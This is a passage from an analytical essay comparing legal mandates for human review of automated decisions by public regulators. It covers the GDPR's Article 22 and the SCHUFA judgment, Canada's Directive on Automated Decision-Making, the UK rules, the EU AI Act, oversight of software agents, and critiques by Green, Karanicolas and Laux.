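Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. An agency might try to avoid the automation condition by having a clerk sign each result. The leading judgment on Article 22 concerned a similar arrangement in private lending, in which one company calculated a score and another formally made the decision.

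The dispute began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions. The data-protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

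In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the CJEU concluded that the score played a determining role and treated its calculation as the decision.

Much of the Court's reasoning concerned a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains.

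The ruling matters to public agencies that buy risk scores from a contractor or receive them from another agency, because having a human at the last step may not be enough to avoid Article 22. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a regulator that calculates its own scores, since that regulator has the information needed to explain them and the gap that concerned the Court would not arise. The Court also set no threshold for "strongly". Following a score in almost all cases is enough, but officers who follow it in seven cases out of ten could argue that they are deciding for themselves.

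The British test is based on human involvement rather than the score. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or behaviour. Britain's data-protection regulator had already taken a similar view of the old law in its 2020 guidance, quoted by Green, which warned that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". The new Act puts the idea into statute but also lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could narrow or widen the duty without another Act.

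Canada's directive has the broadest trigger of these mandates. According to its scope guide, it covers any system that gives an officer a score, recommendation or summary during an administrative decision, even if the officer makes the final choice. The guide's examples include estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. Administrative decisions also include launching an investigation into an individual's conduct, so the directive can cover the early targeting step, which European data law usually does not.

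The guide excludes software that only applies clear statutory rules, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive covers software if people used their judgement to develop its criteria, even if the software applies them mechanically. Australia's aged-care algorithm would probably meet this test, because its designers built it from experts' estimates.

The mandate in the EU's AI Act applies mainly to uses on the Act's high-risk list. Developers can avoid that classification for some minor tasks. According to Bauer, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding someone who has no real power to overrule the software is not enough to avoid it.

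### Gates, switches and impact levels

Baum and Laux call a human in the loop a gate and a human on the loop a switch. They observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires an effective switch.

An agency could satisfy one of these requirements and fail the other. If a clerk must sign every penalty notice but has no power to refuse, each notice passes through a human step, but the arrangement fails Article 14, which requires someone who can override the system. If a well-trained supervisor can stop any notice but lets 10,000 a month go out without looking at them, the agency may have the control Article 14 requires, but each notice she did not examine is a solely automated decision under Article 22.

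Canada requires human review before a decision only when the likely consequences are serious. Before using a system, a department completes the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that converts the answers into a percentage score. Each quarter of the scale corresponds to one of four levels. The score reflects how long the effects of a decision last, whether they are reversible, and the risks of the data. The table shows some of the requirements in the 2023 version of the directive.

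| Level | Likely impact | Human's role | Staff training | Outside expert review | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None required | None | None | None |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | None required | Documentation | At least one expert | None |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | Makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | At least one expert | Deputy head of the department |
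| IV | Very high; permanent | Makes the final decision | Recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

This design applies severity and reversibility, two of the criteria for choosing decision points, without requiring someone to look at every trivial result. Its weakness is that the department answers the questionnaire about its own system. A manager who rates a system Level II instead of Level III avoids both the human decision and the deputy head's approval, but must still publish the assessment, so outsiders can object.

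At Levels III and IV, the Canadian directive requires specific points for human intervention and a final decision "made by a human", but it does not explicitly require that the human be free to reject the software's result. In Australia, aged-care delegates formally make the final decision, but the law binds them to the algorithm's method. A Canadian department could copy that arrangement and claim to comply with the directive, although it would have difficulty explaining the purpose of the intervention points.

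Other mandates provide for human review after the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising solely automated decisions under the GDPR must include at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. Britain's Article 22C provides similar rights. Under M-25-21, federal agencies must give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. In each case the decision may take effect before a person examines it. This does little harm if the decision delays a refund by a week, but it could put a trader with no savings out of business before her review begins.

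### What the reviewer needs

The value of a legal right to human intervention depends on the reviewer's authority, competence, information and time. The GDPR requires intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the processing, but does not describe the person who intervenes. European data-protection authorities added some detail in guidance. According to Green, they expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant information.

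The AI Act is much more specific. According to Bauer's summary, Article 14 requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and be able to disregard the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

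Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that these are standards of capability, which outsiders cannot easily verify. An inspector can confirm that an agency appointed a reviewer and sent her on a course, but it is much harder to establish whether she would notice a wrong result late on a busy day. The inspector could insert files with known errors into her queue, but Article 14 does not spell out such a test.

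Canada bases its training requirements on a system's impact level and requires enough training for staff to review, explain and oversee the system. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft for consultation, proposed extending the training requirement to each employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions with such a system. The change would matter in an agency that trains its technical team thoroughly but its caseworkers very little.

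None of these mandates sets a minimum time for each review. An officer who approves 400 notices in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. She may have full legal authority and a certificate and still not have time to open the supporting documents. A legislature could set a maximum caseload, as some do for children per nursery teacher. The limit would need to vary by type of decision, because checking the address on a fine takes less time than judging whether a kitchen is dangerous. The legislature could also require the agency to set its own limits, publish them and defend them to an auditor.

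### Reasons, notice and appeal

People who do not know that software was involved in a decision cannot ask for a human to review it. The GDPR therefore requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. How much explanation this entitles them to is disputed. The British safeguards also begin with giving people information about the decision.

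Canada requires notice before the decision at every level above the first. At the higher levels, the agency must also give the affected person a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service or "involves a regulatory action". The last phrase helps the businesses a regulator supervises, because a penalty or suspension is not a denied benefit. Agencies must also give clients any available means of challenging the decision. The 2024 draft would require those means to be timely, effective and easy to access.

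The mandates focus much less on the reviewer's reasons than on the software's. The AI Act requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but these may record only that an officer clicked "approve" at 10:42, and need not show what she read or why she agreed. When an appeal tribunal later asks whether the review was meaningful, the agency may have no evidence except her memory of one file among hundreds.

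The Canadian draft proposed that departments record human overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use the findings to correct problems. These records would help an auditor who could not repeat every decision. If officers overrode none of 5,000 recommendations, either the system was extremely accurate or they had stopped checking. If they overrode 40%, the department should probably reconsider using the system. Neither rate is conclusive, but an auditor could use it to decide which files to examine.

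Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after that consultation. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as greater transparency, stronger senior-level accountability, and better testing and monitoring. Those aims match the draft, but the summary is too general to show whether every proposed clause survived.

### Who answers for the system

Under Canada's directive, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another person named by the head of the department, must ensure that the department completes the impact assessment, tests the system for bias, trains its staff and monitors the results. The 2024 draft would require that other person to be a "senior official", which would stop a department from giving the job to a junior analyst. It would also require the responsible official to approve a summary of how the system is fair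 and effective, and send it to the Treasury Board's staff before the system goes live.

The GDPR instead places responsibility on the organisation, which must be able to show that it complies. This avoids scapegoating one employee for a system that several departments built. But a person with a complaint may have no individual to address, and everyone in a large agency can assume somebody else is dealing with it.

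Enforcement differs even more. The Canadian directive is enforced by the same government it binds. Non-compliance can bring any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate, with separate consequences for institutions and individuals. The directive does not itself give an affected person a right to sue. A department that cannot meet a requirement can apply to an internal board for an exception.

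Similarly, the American memorandum requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that fails the minimum practices, but it allows an agency's own chief AI officer to waive a requirement in writing. An agency under pressure to cut a backlog therefore decides for itself whether the pressure justifies an exception, although it must report its waivers to the Office of Management and Budget.

People in the EU can complain to an independent data-protection authority and then go to court, as OQ did. She complained in October 2018, the authority ruled against her in June 2020, and the CJEU gave its judgment in December 2023. More than five years after her complaint, she still had no final ruling, because the CJEU sent the case back to Wiesbaden for the court there to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. Fines are the penalty that worries companies most, but the GDPR lets each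 member state decide whether authorities may fine public bodies, so in some countries an agency can break the rules without risking one.

### Suspending a trader's licence

Suppose a regulator licenses market traders and uses a model to predict serious breaches of safety rules. The regulator proposes to suspend the licence of any trader with a score above 80. One trader, a woman who runs a food stall in her own name, scores 86. Another, a limited company with 30 vans, scores 91.

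If the software suspends the stallholder's licence by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR clearly applies, because the decision is automated, has a legal effect and uses her personal data. The regulator would need a national or EU law that both authorises automated suspensions and lays down safeguards, including a human to hear her objections. A general power to suspend licences might not be enough.

The regulator might instead have an officer confirm each suspension. If officers confirmed 490 of 500 proposals after a glance at the score, the stallholder could use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that the score was the real decision. Her argument would be stronger if a private contractor had calculated the score. If the officers visited each stall and used the score only to decide where to go first, they would base the suspension on what they found, and it would probably fall outside Article 22.

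The company has no such argument, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. The AI Act would probably not help either trader, since Annex III has no category for business licensing. Even if the system fell within a listed use, the oversight duties would not apply until December 2027. The company would have to rely on ordinary administrative law, such as the rights to be heard and to appeal.

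Canada's directive would apply only if a federal department issued the licences. It would then cover both traders, whether or not an officer confirmed the result, because the scope guide counts businesses as clients. The requirements would depend on the system's impact level. A system that suspends licences for two days might reach only Level II, where no human is necessary. One that suspends them indefinitely could put traders out of business, which suggests Level III, where a human must make the final decision and the deputy head's approval is required. A system that does both gets a single assessment, so the department should score it by its most serious use. Both traders would be entitled to notice beforehand. At Level III, they would also receive an explanation of the suspension, because it is a regulatory action.

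Under the British rules, the first question is whether an officer was meaningfully involved. If the officer only glanced at the score, the suspension is solely automated, but that makes it unlawful under the new articles only if it relies on sensitive data. The regulator must tell the stallholder about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The regulator still needs a legal power to suspend licences, and a court could still find the procedure unfair. As in the EU, the company has no rights under these articles.

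In Canada, a human could therefore have to decide before the same stallholder is suspended. In Britain, she could have a right to ask for a human decision afterwards, and in the EU, an automated suspension could be prohibited unless a statute provides otherwise. The company has the least protection under European data law, but in Canada it has as much as the stallholder does.

### Software agents and the missing decision point

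All these rules assume that somebody can point to a decision. That becomes difficult with a software agent, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines as a system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. A licensing agent instructed to clear the backlog of renewals might open a trader's file, request her inspection history, match her name to a complaint, lower her reliability rating, decide not to ask for more evidence, draft a letter and schedule a suspension.

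If the mandate requires an officer to review the file only after the agent has finished, she sees one that looks complete and persuasive. She can't tell from it that the agent left out one complaint as irrelevant and matched another to the wrong trader. If the mandate instead requires approval for every action, 300 renewals with 12 actions each would produce 3,600 requests. Most would be trivial, and an officer would soon approve them unread.

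The SCHUFA test does not identify the right step either. A court would have to decide which intermediate result the final decision drew on strongly, and it might be several together. Canada's scope guide deals with part of this problem by covering systems that make one or more decisions in a series leading to the final one. At the higher impact levels, however, the department has to provide specific points for human intervention. This is straightforward if the software follows the same sequence each time, but harder with an agent that may take 12 steps for one trader and 40 for the next, in an order nobody planned.

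A person's role can also change from one action to the next. In an example from Baum and Laux, a driver must confirm a self-driving car's lane changes but can only override its choice of route, and cannot react fast enough to correct its emergency braking. The driver is a gate for the first action, a switch for the second, and neither for the third, which the driver can influence only by adjusting the settings beforehand. A licensing officer could have the same mix of roles, so a court would learn very little from a single label for the whole system.

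Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work when agents act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for people to review their actions as they happen. A regulator could let its agent collect inspection records and draft letters, but require a person to approve any act that changes someone's legal position or sends their information to another body. The mandate would then apply to types of action instead of one final decision. Baum and Laux leave the fuller theory for later work.

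Agencies would also have to change how they supervise software. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials described approvals triggered by events, such as a new project or a new type of data, with little continuing oversight once a system was in use. All six came from one training course, so they are a narrow sample even for Germany, but Canada's approvals before use follow a similar pattern. This pattern suits systems whose behavior changes little over time.

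Schmitz and colleagues argue that specialist compliance units could not keep up with the number of events that agents generate. They would give continuous oversight to the departments that use the agents, while keeping some central control. But their interviews show that officials in those departments often had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw additional oversight as a burden.

Responsibility is also hard to trace. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a database, but not whose legal authority it was acting under. They propose registering every agent to an identifiable legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal rules as it works. They designed the architecture they are promoting, and they list its empirical validation as an open question. Registration would still extend the idea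 behind Canada's responsible official to software that moves between departments.

Rules set in advance have the problem Citron identified with encoding standards. A regulator can forbid an agent to suspend a licence without approval, because suspension is easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell the agent to stop whenever a trader might have a reasonable excuse. A person still has to consider the excuse, so she needs a record of the evidence the agent left out of the file.

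## The case for overseeing the institution instead of the single decision

A human review mandate protects people only if the reviewer can tell a good result from a bad one. Green thinks most reviewers cannot. He argues that the mandates nevertheless make poor systems look safe, which lets agency leaders and vendors pass blame to front-line staff. He wants legislatures to control whether an agency may use a system at all. Almost all his evidence comes from courts, police forces, child protection, welfare offices and laboratory experiments, so applying it to regulators takes some inference.

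### Checking a better forecaster

An agency usually adopts a predictive model because the model forecasts better than its staff do. A human review mandate then requires the same staff to catch the model's mistakes, often without seeing how it reached a result. Green considers this harder than forecasting unaided, a point he takes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Most of the experiments he reviewed found that people override software at the wrong times, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

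The irony applies to some regulators more than others. A financial supervisor who checks an alert for insider trading may have little to go on except the data the model has already analysed. A food inspector can collect evidence the model never had by visiting and looking in the fridge, so she doesn't need to analyse the same data better than the model did.

Green also objects to treating overrides as proof of quality. European guidance takes near-constant agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is really automated, so an agency needs its officers to disagree fairly often. Suppose a regulator's model proposes 100 fines and 99 are correct. An officer who cancels ten to show her independence makes at least nine mistakes. If 30 of the fines are wrong, the regulator should repair the model or stop using it instead of hoping she finds all 30.

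Frequent overrides do not always mean that a model is bad. A model may rank polluters accurately by the size of their leaks but omit whether the owners reported the leaks themselves. Green would have the agency add the missing factor or drop the model. He doubts that officers can account for it themselves, because people tend to give more weight to whatever the software measures without noticing.

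### *State v. Loomis*

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult risk scores at sentencing. The scores came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. As Green describes the ruling, the court worried that the scores might be wrong or biased, so it required a list of known concerns to accompany them. To protect due process, it said a score could inform parts of a sentence but not determine them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score.

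Green finds this circular, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at scores that may not change any. A regulator could make the same mistake by telling officers to consult a risk score but to suspend only those licences they would have suspended anyway.

The contradiction is less complete than Green makes it. The court's remark about the same sentence concerned one defendant, and a factor can change some decisions without being the sole reason for any of them. A judge hesitating between two years and three might reasonably let a score settle the choice. In practice, though, neither the judge nor an appeal court can easily tell whether the score settled a close choice or was the main reason for the sentence. An instruction to use it only a little is therefore almost impossible to enforce.

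### A reviewer for show

A limit on solely automated decisions gives an agency a reason to add a token reviewer. If a licensing office wants to automate 10,000 refusals a year, it can seek a statute that authorises this and provides safeguards, or it can pay a clerk to click "approve", which is cheaper. Green warned in 2022 that, read literally, laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR would let an agency avoid the limit with any nominal human involvement.

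*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incentive in a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. The title is modelled on "greenwashing" and refers to language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human in the loop without explaining what that person does. The paper is a short argument, not a study, and neither Wilson and colleagues nor Green counted how many agencies have hired reviewers for show.

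Since Green wrote, the SCHUFA judgment and Britain's 2025 Act have made it riskier for an agency to appoint a token reviewer. But the agency can still give the reviewer full authority in her job description, and outsiders would struggle to prove that she never uses it.

Reviewers also make a system easier to defend in public. Allegheny County said that its child-neglect screening tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers used their discretion. One evaluation gave this assurance some support, finding that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But an agency can give the same assurance without such evidence, and most human review mandates don't require the agency to provide it.

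### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the failure, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

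Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to put it into service.

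The Detroit officers share some of the blame because they could have investigated properly, and Green does not ask for complete immunity. He would judge staff by whether the agency should have been using the system and whether it could reasonably have expected them to oversee it. Australia's aged-care assessors have a stronger defence than the detective did, because their department forbade them to correct the results it later blamed them for.

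Agencies can also use reviewers to both claim credit and avoid criticism. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support to offer job seekers, but when people objected, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" for human staff. A regulator could do the same with a risk score, telling the finance ministry that the score is accurate while telling the firms it supervises that the score plays only a modest role.

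Green would object to some systems even if their reviewers were perfect. He thinks police facial recognition is unjust however accurate it becomes, and he fears that good oversight would make it harder to oppose. This part of his case depends on a view about policing rather than on what reviewers can do. Someone who approves of a system's purpose, such as finding restaurants with rats, has no reason to regret that effective reviewers make it more legitimate.

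### What an agency would have to prove

Green would require an agency to write a report before it adopts software for high-stakes decisions. The report must first show that the software suits the decision, and Green would forbid some uses. For the rest, the agency must consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, based on evidence rather than on whether staff trust it. The agency must test the software's accuracy and fairness on the specific task, show that it can measure the outcome properly, and disclose the code, the training data and how the developers built the system. It must provide stronger proof when the stakes are higher.

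Chicago's food inspection model would have had trouble passing this test. It relied on who would carry out the inspection, which suggests that the recorded violations partly measured how strict the inspectors were.

The table shows what Green recommends for each combination of discretion and trustworthiness, with illustrations from the work of regulators.

| Need for discretion | Trustworthiness of the software | Who should decide | Illustration |
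|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Mainly or only the software | A well-tested model ranks cafés for inspection |
| Low | Low | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the software helps | An untested model ranks cafés for inspection |
| High | High | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the software helps | A well-tested model estimates the harm from a leak before an officer sets the fine |
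| High | Low | Only people | A vendor's secret model scores traders' excuses for a breach |

If people will work with the software, the agency must also show that the two together make better decisions. Green suggests starting with quick online experiments on members of the public, which can reveal obvious problems, and then testing the officers who would use the system. The agency could deploy the system only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that officers could oversee it. It would then have to keep monitoring its use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

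A trial at the US Patent and Trademark Office shows how useful such tests can be. Karanicolas recounts that the office piloted a system called Sigma and found that it improved efficiency only for users with a background in computer science. The office never deployed it. A test of the software alone could have missed this limitation, and so could a law that only required an examiner to approve each result.

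These tests need a right answer to compare with the officers' decisions. A food regulator could give inspectors old files and see whether they predict the violations that colleagues later found, but it has no right answer for whether a £5,000 fine was proportionate. Karanicolas makes a similar point about enforcement decisions, which often involve value judgements. An agency could still measure whether officers agree with one another or with a panel of experts, but this is weaker evidence. Green's proposal would therefore tend to keep software out of the most discretionary decisions, sometimes because nobody could measure its effect rather than because anyone had found harm.

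The second stage is public review. Green offers a 2018 ordinance from Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model for cities. Before a department there uses surveillance technology, it must publish a report on the proposed uses and their effects, and the city council must discuss the report at a public meeting and vote on it. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a version of "notice and comment", the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how it has taken them into account. The two models differ more than Green acknowledges, because the council can refuse a department's request, whereas under ordinary notice and comment the agency makes the final decision, subject to review by the courts.

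### Two plans for American federal agencies

Karanicolas's 2024 report for ACUS is closer to the work of regulators because it is about enforcement. It presents his own views, not the Conference's. Karanicolas calls a human in the loop an "unsatisfactory" solution because people tend to defer to automated recommendations. He adds that reviewing each recommendation thoroughly may take an officer as long as deciding the case herself, in which case the agency gains nothing. He suggests that for some very sensitive enforcement tasks, it might be better to let staff use AI only for research.

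Even research tools can shape a decision. If software selects the 20 documents that an investigator reads, she may reach the conclusion those documents support without seeing a recommendation. Karanicolas therefore wants agencies to assess how much a system influences the final decision, not only whether a human reviewed it. This would cover inspection rankings, which most human review mandates do not cover.

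He also wants agencies to plan from the start how to retire a system that fails. Regulators have a particular reason to keep a bad system, because if an agency admits that its model was unreliable, every firm it penalised with the model's help has a new argument on appeal, and some of those appeals may last for years. A withdrawal plan reduces the disruption but does not remove this incentive.

*Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary concept paper from Georgetown University, goes further in separating the treatment of individuals from the correction of systems. Its proposals on automated decisions mostly concern benefits and taxes. People could talk to a trained official who explains the process and flags troubling cases but can't change a decision. Agency leaders would have to go through their own automated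 procedures, which might teach them more than a report would.

Other staff would look for patterns. The agency would publish monthly approval or audit rates for different groups and, where feasible, consider appeals together instead of one at a time. Experts would decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's answer, concentrating on the types of case where errors are most likely. This avoids automation bias because reviewers can't defer to a recommendation they haven't seen. If the checks revealed a fault, the agency would reprocess every affected case, reverse wrongful denials automatically and apologise.

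A regulator could use the same method. Suppose 40 small builders appeal against safety fines and 31 of them had recently changed their company name. An officer who reads one file sees a builder with a poor record. A team with all 40 can work out that the software is matching builders to other firms' violations, and can cancel the fines of those who never appealed. (Blind review would work less well for choosing inspections, because a regulator does not know what it would have found at premises it left out.)

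Cohen and colleagues also propose two new bodies. A government information commission would collect and publish information about what agencies do, so that the public would not have to file individual requests for it. An Office of Government Integrity would monitor how agencies use technology and data, and would coordinate the existing inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside each agency. Its staff could inspect agencies' systems but not alter them, and would have no direct access to citizens' personal data. Permanent logs would record everything the staff did.

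The Office could not block a system, no matter how harmful it judged it to be. It could only alert the White House, Congress and the public. Cohen and colleagues chose this limit because an overseer with too much power could obstruct necessary work. But the limit does not fit well with their own view that disclosure alone may not bring about change and that oversight should include specified consequences. As the GAO's recommendations on AI have already shown, agencies can easily decline advice from a body that cannot compel them.

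### A dispute over what the law should require

Green criticises mandates for human review, but he too wants a statute that agencies cannot quietly ignore. Defenders of human review want the statute to guarantee a qualified reviewer, whereas Green wants it to make the agency prove that its whole arrangement works, whether or not that includes a reviewer.

A regulator that buys a secret model to propose licence suspensions could satisfy many human review mandates by having a competent officer confirm each suspension, but Green's rules would forbid the purchase. If tests showed that a model judged a simple technical requirement more accurately than staff did, Green's rules could let it decide alone. A strict human review mandate would still require an officer, who would probably add cost and might add errors.

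Canada already combines the two approaches for its highest-impact systems, which need both a human decision and the Treasury Board's approval. Karanicolas reports that departments have been keen to use the Board's expertise even when they don't need its approval, so central oversight need not be adversarial. But the Board is part of the government, and public consultation is optional. In 2022, Green found no policy that required an agency to test its staff and software together before launch.

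### Delay, capture and individual remedies

Prior approval delays good systems as well as bad ones. If approving a tool like the Environmental Protection Agency's model for targeting hazardous-waste inspections took two years, inspectors would keep missing violations that it could have found. Green's rules also favour existing practice, because no agency has to justify it by experiment. Cohen and colleagues, who share much of his scepticism about human review, warn that extra procedures can paralyse agencies and give an advantage to those who can afford to use them.

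Green limits the damage by applying his procedure only to uses whose stakes exceed some threshold, but he does not say where the threshold lies. If it excludes inspection rankings, his proposal will miss the same systems that human review misses. A legislature could instead let the agency gather evidence while its application is pending, through a trial in which inspectors don't see the model's predictions. The legislature would also have to decide when a revised model needs new approval. Voting on every monthly update would be unreasonable, but if no update needed a vote, the model in use might eventually have little in common with the one the public approved.

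Approval bodies are also open to capture, and the problem is different for regulators. A welfare office that invites comments on a new system hears from claimants and their advocates, whereas a financial regulator hears from the banks that the system will monitor, which may oppose a surveillance model because it is effective. Cohen and colleagues describe how powerful companies flood consultations with supportive comments and fund apparently independent groups. Publishing the model's details would also help firms evade it. Karanicolas would let agencies withhold information only if disclosure would clearly harm enforcement and the harm outweighed the public interest.

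A government that dislikes an oversight body can cut its funding or dismiss its staff. Cohen and colleagues say that the current American administration has dismissed most agencies' inspectors general. An approval body with three employees and 200 applications must either approve them with little scrutiny or let them pile up. Moving the body outside the executive only partly helps. Karanicolas observes that independent overseers are more likely to expose problems but meet more resistance when they try to get those problems fixed.

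Underfunded approval bodies would have to rely on agencies' own reports, which tend to be optimistic. Karanicolas cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which assumed that certain waste would have no effect on the environment because it would be stored in a sealed repository. The commission later conceded that the risk of a leak was unknown but still treated it as practically zero. A proposed disposal site then turned out to have fractures in its bedrock. The case did not involve software, but a regulator that assesses its own model has the same motive to treat a small risk as zero.

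Approving a system does not help the people it treats wrongly. A model that is right 98% of the time could pass every test Green proposes. If a regulator used it for 5,000 licence decisions, about 100 traders would still receive the wrong one, and each would need someone with the power to correct it quickly. Karanicolas acknowledges that methods for managing risk across a whole system deal poorly with harm to individuals. He suggests compensation for specific harms, and a rule that successful appeals, or a certain number of them, trigger a new assessment of the system.

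The Georgetown plan is weak on this point. Its front-line officials could explain a decision but not change it, which is roughly the position of Australia's aged-care assessors. Automatic correction would help once the agency had found a pattern, but a trader with an unusual problem may be the only person affected. Cohen and colleagues accept that some appeals are constitutionally necessary. A trader whose penalty stops her from working also needs an official who can suspend it until her appeal is heard.

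### Institutionalised distrust

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are often unreliable, either because they lack competence or have bad incentives. He would keep them, but design institutions on the assumption that the overseers will fail. Democracies already treat politicians this way. Voters give them power for a fixed term, courts can overrule them, and they share many decisions with people who may disagree. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI from this tradition: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, legal accountability and transparency.

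A licensing regulator could apply these principles fairly cheaply. Two officers might review each proposed suspension separately and write down their reasons before comparing answers. Neither would hold the job for more than a year or report to the manager whose targets depend on the number of suspensions. An outside auditor could secretly add files with known errors to their queue, and a tribunal could overturn their decisions.

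This arrangement gives the trader a person who can change the outcome, which Green's proposal does not guarantee, and it does not assume that person is competent. It costs more than a single reviewer, and it cannot show whether the regulator should be using the model at all. If both officers believe the software when it is wrong, they will agree on the same wrong answer, so the regulator would still need to test them together before relying on them.

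## The case for changing agency culture first

Laux's two officers would protect a trader only if each were willing to tell a manager that the software was wrong. Some officials and researchers think this willingness matters more than procedure, and that a legislature cannot create it. They would start with agency culture, meaning what managers measure, how they treat staff who disagree, and whether anyone reports faults. Their evidence about regulators is mainly official guidance and a survey of financial supervisors. The closest studies of how organisations put a tool or a law into practice are about police forces and private companies.

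### What a statute cannot order

A statute can give officers the authority to reject a model's recommendation and require their training and signature, but it cannot make them look for reasons to disagree. An officer who stops reading at the first page that supports the model signs the same form as a colleague who reads the whole file. How carefully officers read depends partly on what happened to the last person who overrode the model, because everyone in the office will know if he spent an afternoon defending himself to the director.

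Disagreeing with an automated recommendation also takes time. Suppose a licensing officer must close 40 files in an eight-hour day. She needs five minutes to approve a recommendation and an hour to override one, because she has to collect evidence and write reasons. If she closes all 40 files, she can override at most five recommendations. If eight recommendations are wrong, she has to miss her target or let at least three errors through. A legislature could cap her caseload, but her manager would still decide whether to thank her for finding errors or ask why she was slower than her colleagues.

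Overriding individual decisions doesn't fix some faults. An officer who notices that the model confuses traders with similar names can correct the two files without reporting the problem. To get the model fixed, she may have to tell a director that a system he championed doesn't work. Whistleblowing laws may help her if she makes a formal disclosure and loses her job, but they are little use if she mentions the problem at a team meeting and is given duller work for six months.

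Accountability mandates have a similar weakness. An article in Just Security about American federal agencies argues that risk assessments depend on officials' good faith. Managers under pressure to cut budgets and staff can treat an assessment as a formality, and those who have already spent heavily on a tool have a reason to call it a success. The article proposes an independent commission to review the assessments, but the same managers would still write them.

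Australia's unlawful cancellations of unemployment payments, which nobody inside the department noticed, fit this account, but the computer system was also to blame, so culture was at most part of the cause. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, happened in countries with well-developed administrative law.

### Signs an outsider can check

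A minister can promise to change an agency's culture without saying what will change. Anyone who proposes such a change should be able to name what they would look at before and after. The table breaks culture into five components for an office where staff review a model's recommendations.

| Component | What an outsider can check | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether officers practise with the tool they will use, on files with known errors | A general online course that ends with a certificate |
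| Performance targets | What managers count, and whether an override earns credit for the time it takes | Files closed per day is the only measure |
| Treatment of overrides | How much work an override takes compared with an approval, and who has to agree to it | Only overrides need a manager's signature |
| Channels for raising concerns | How many faults staff reported, how soon the agency answered and what it changed | No reports in a year from an office with thousands of files |
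| Conduct of leaders | What they ask about in meetings, and whether they have ever paused a tool | They ask only how much time the tool has saved |

None of these signs is conclusive. An office with no fault reports might have an excellent model, so an auditor would also need to survey staff anonymously about faults they know of but haven't reported. The components also depend on one another. Training officers to find errors, for example, will do little good if they have only a minute to review each file.

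### New Zealand's advice to regulators

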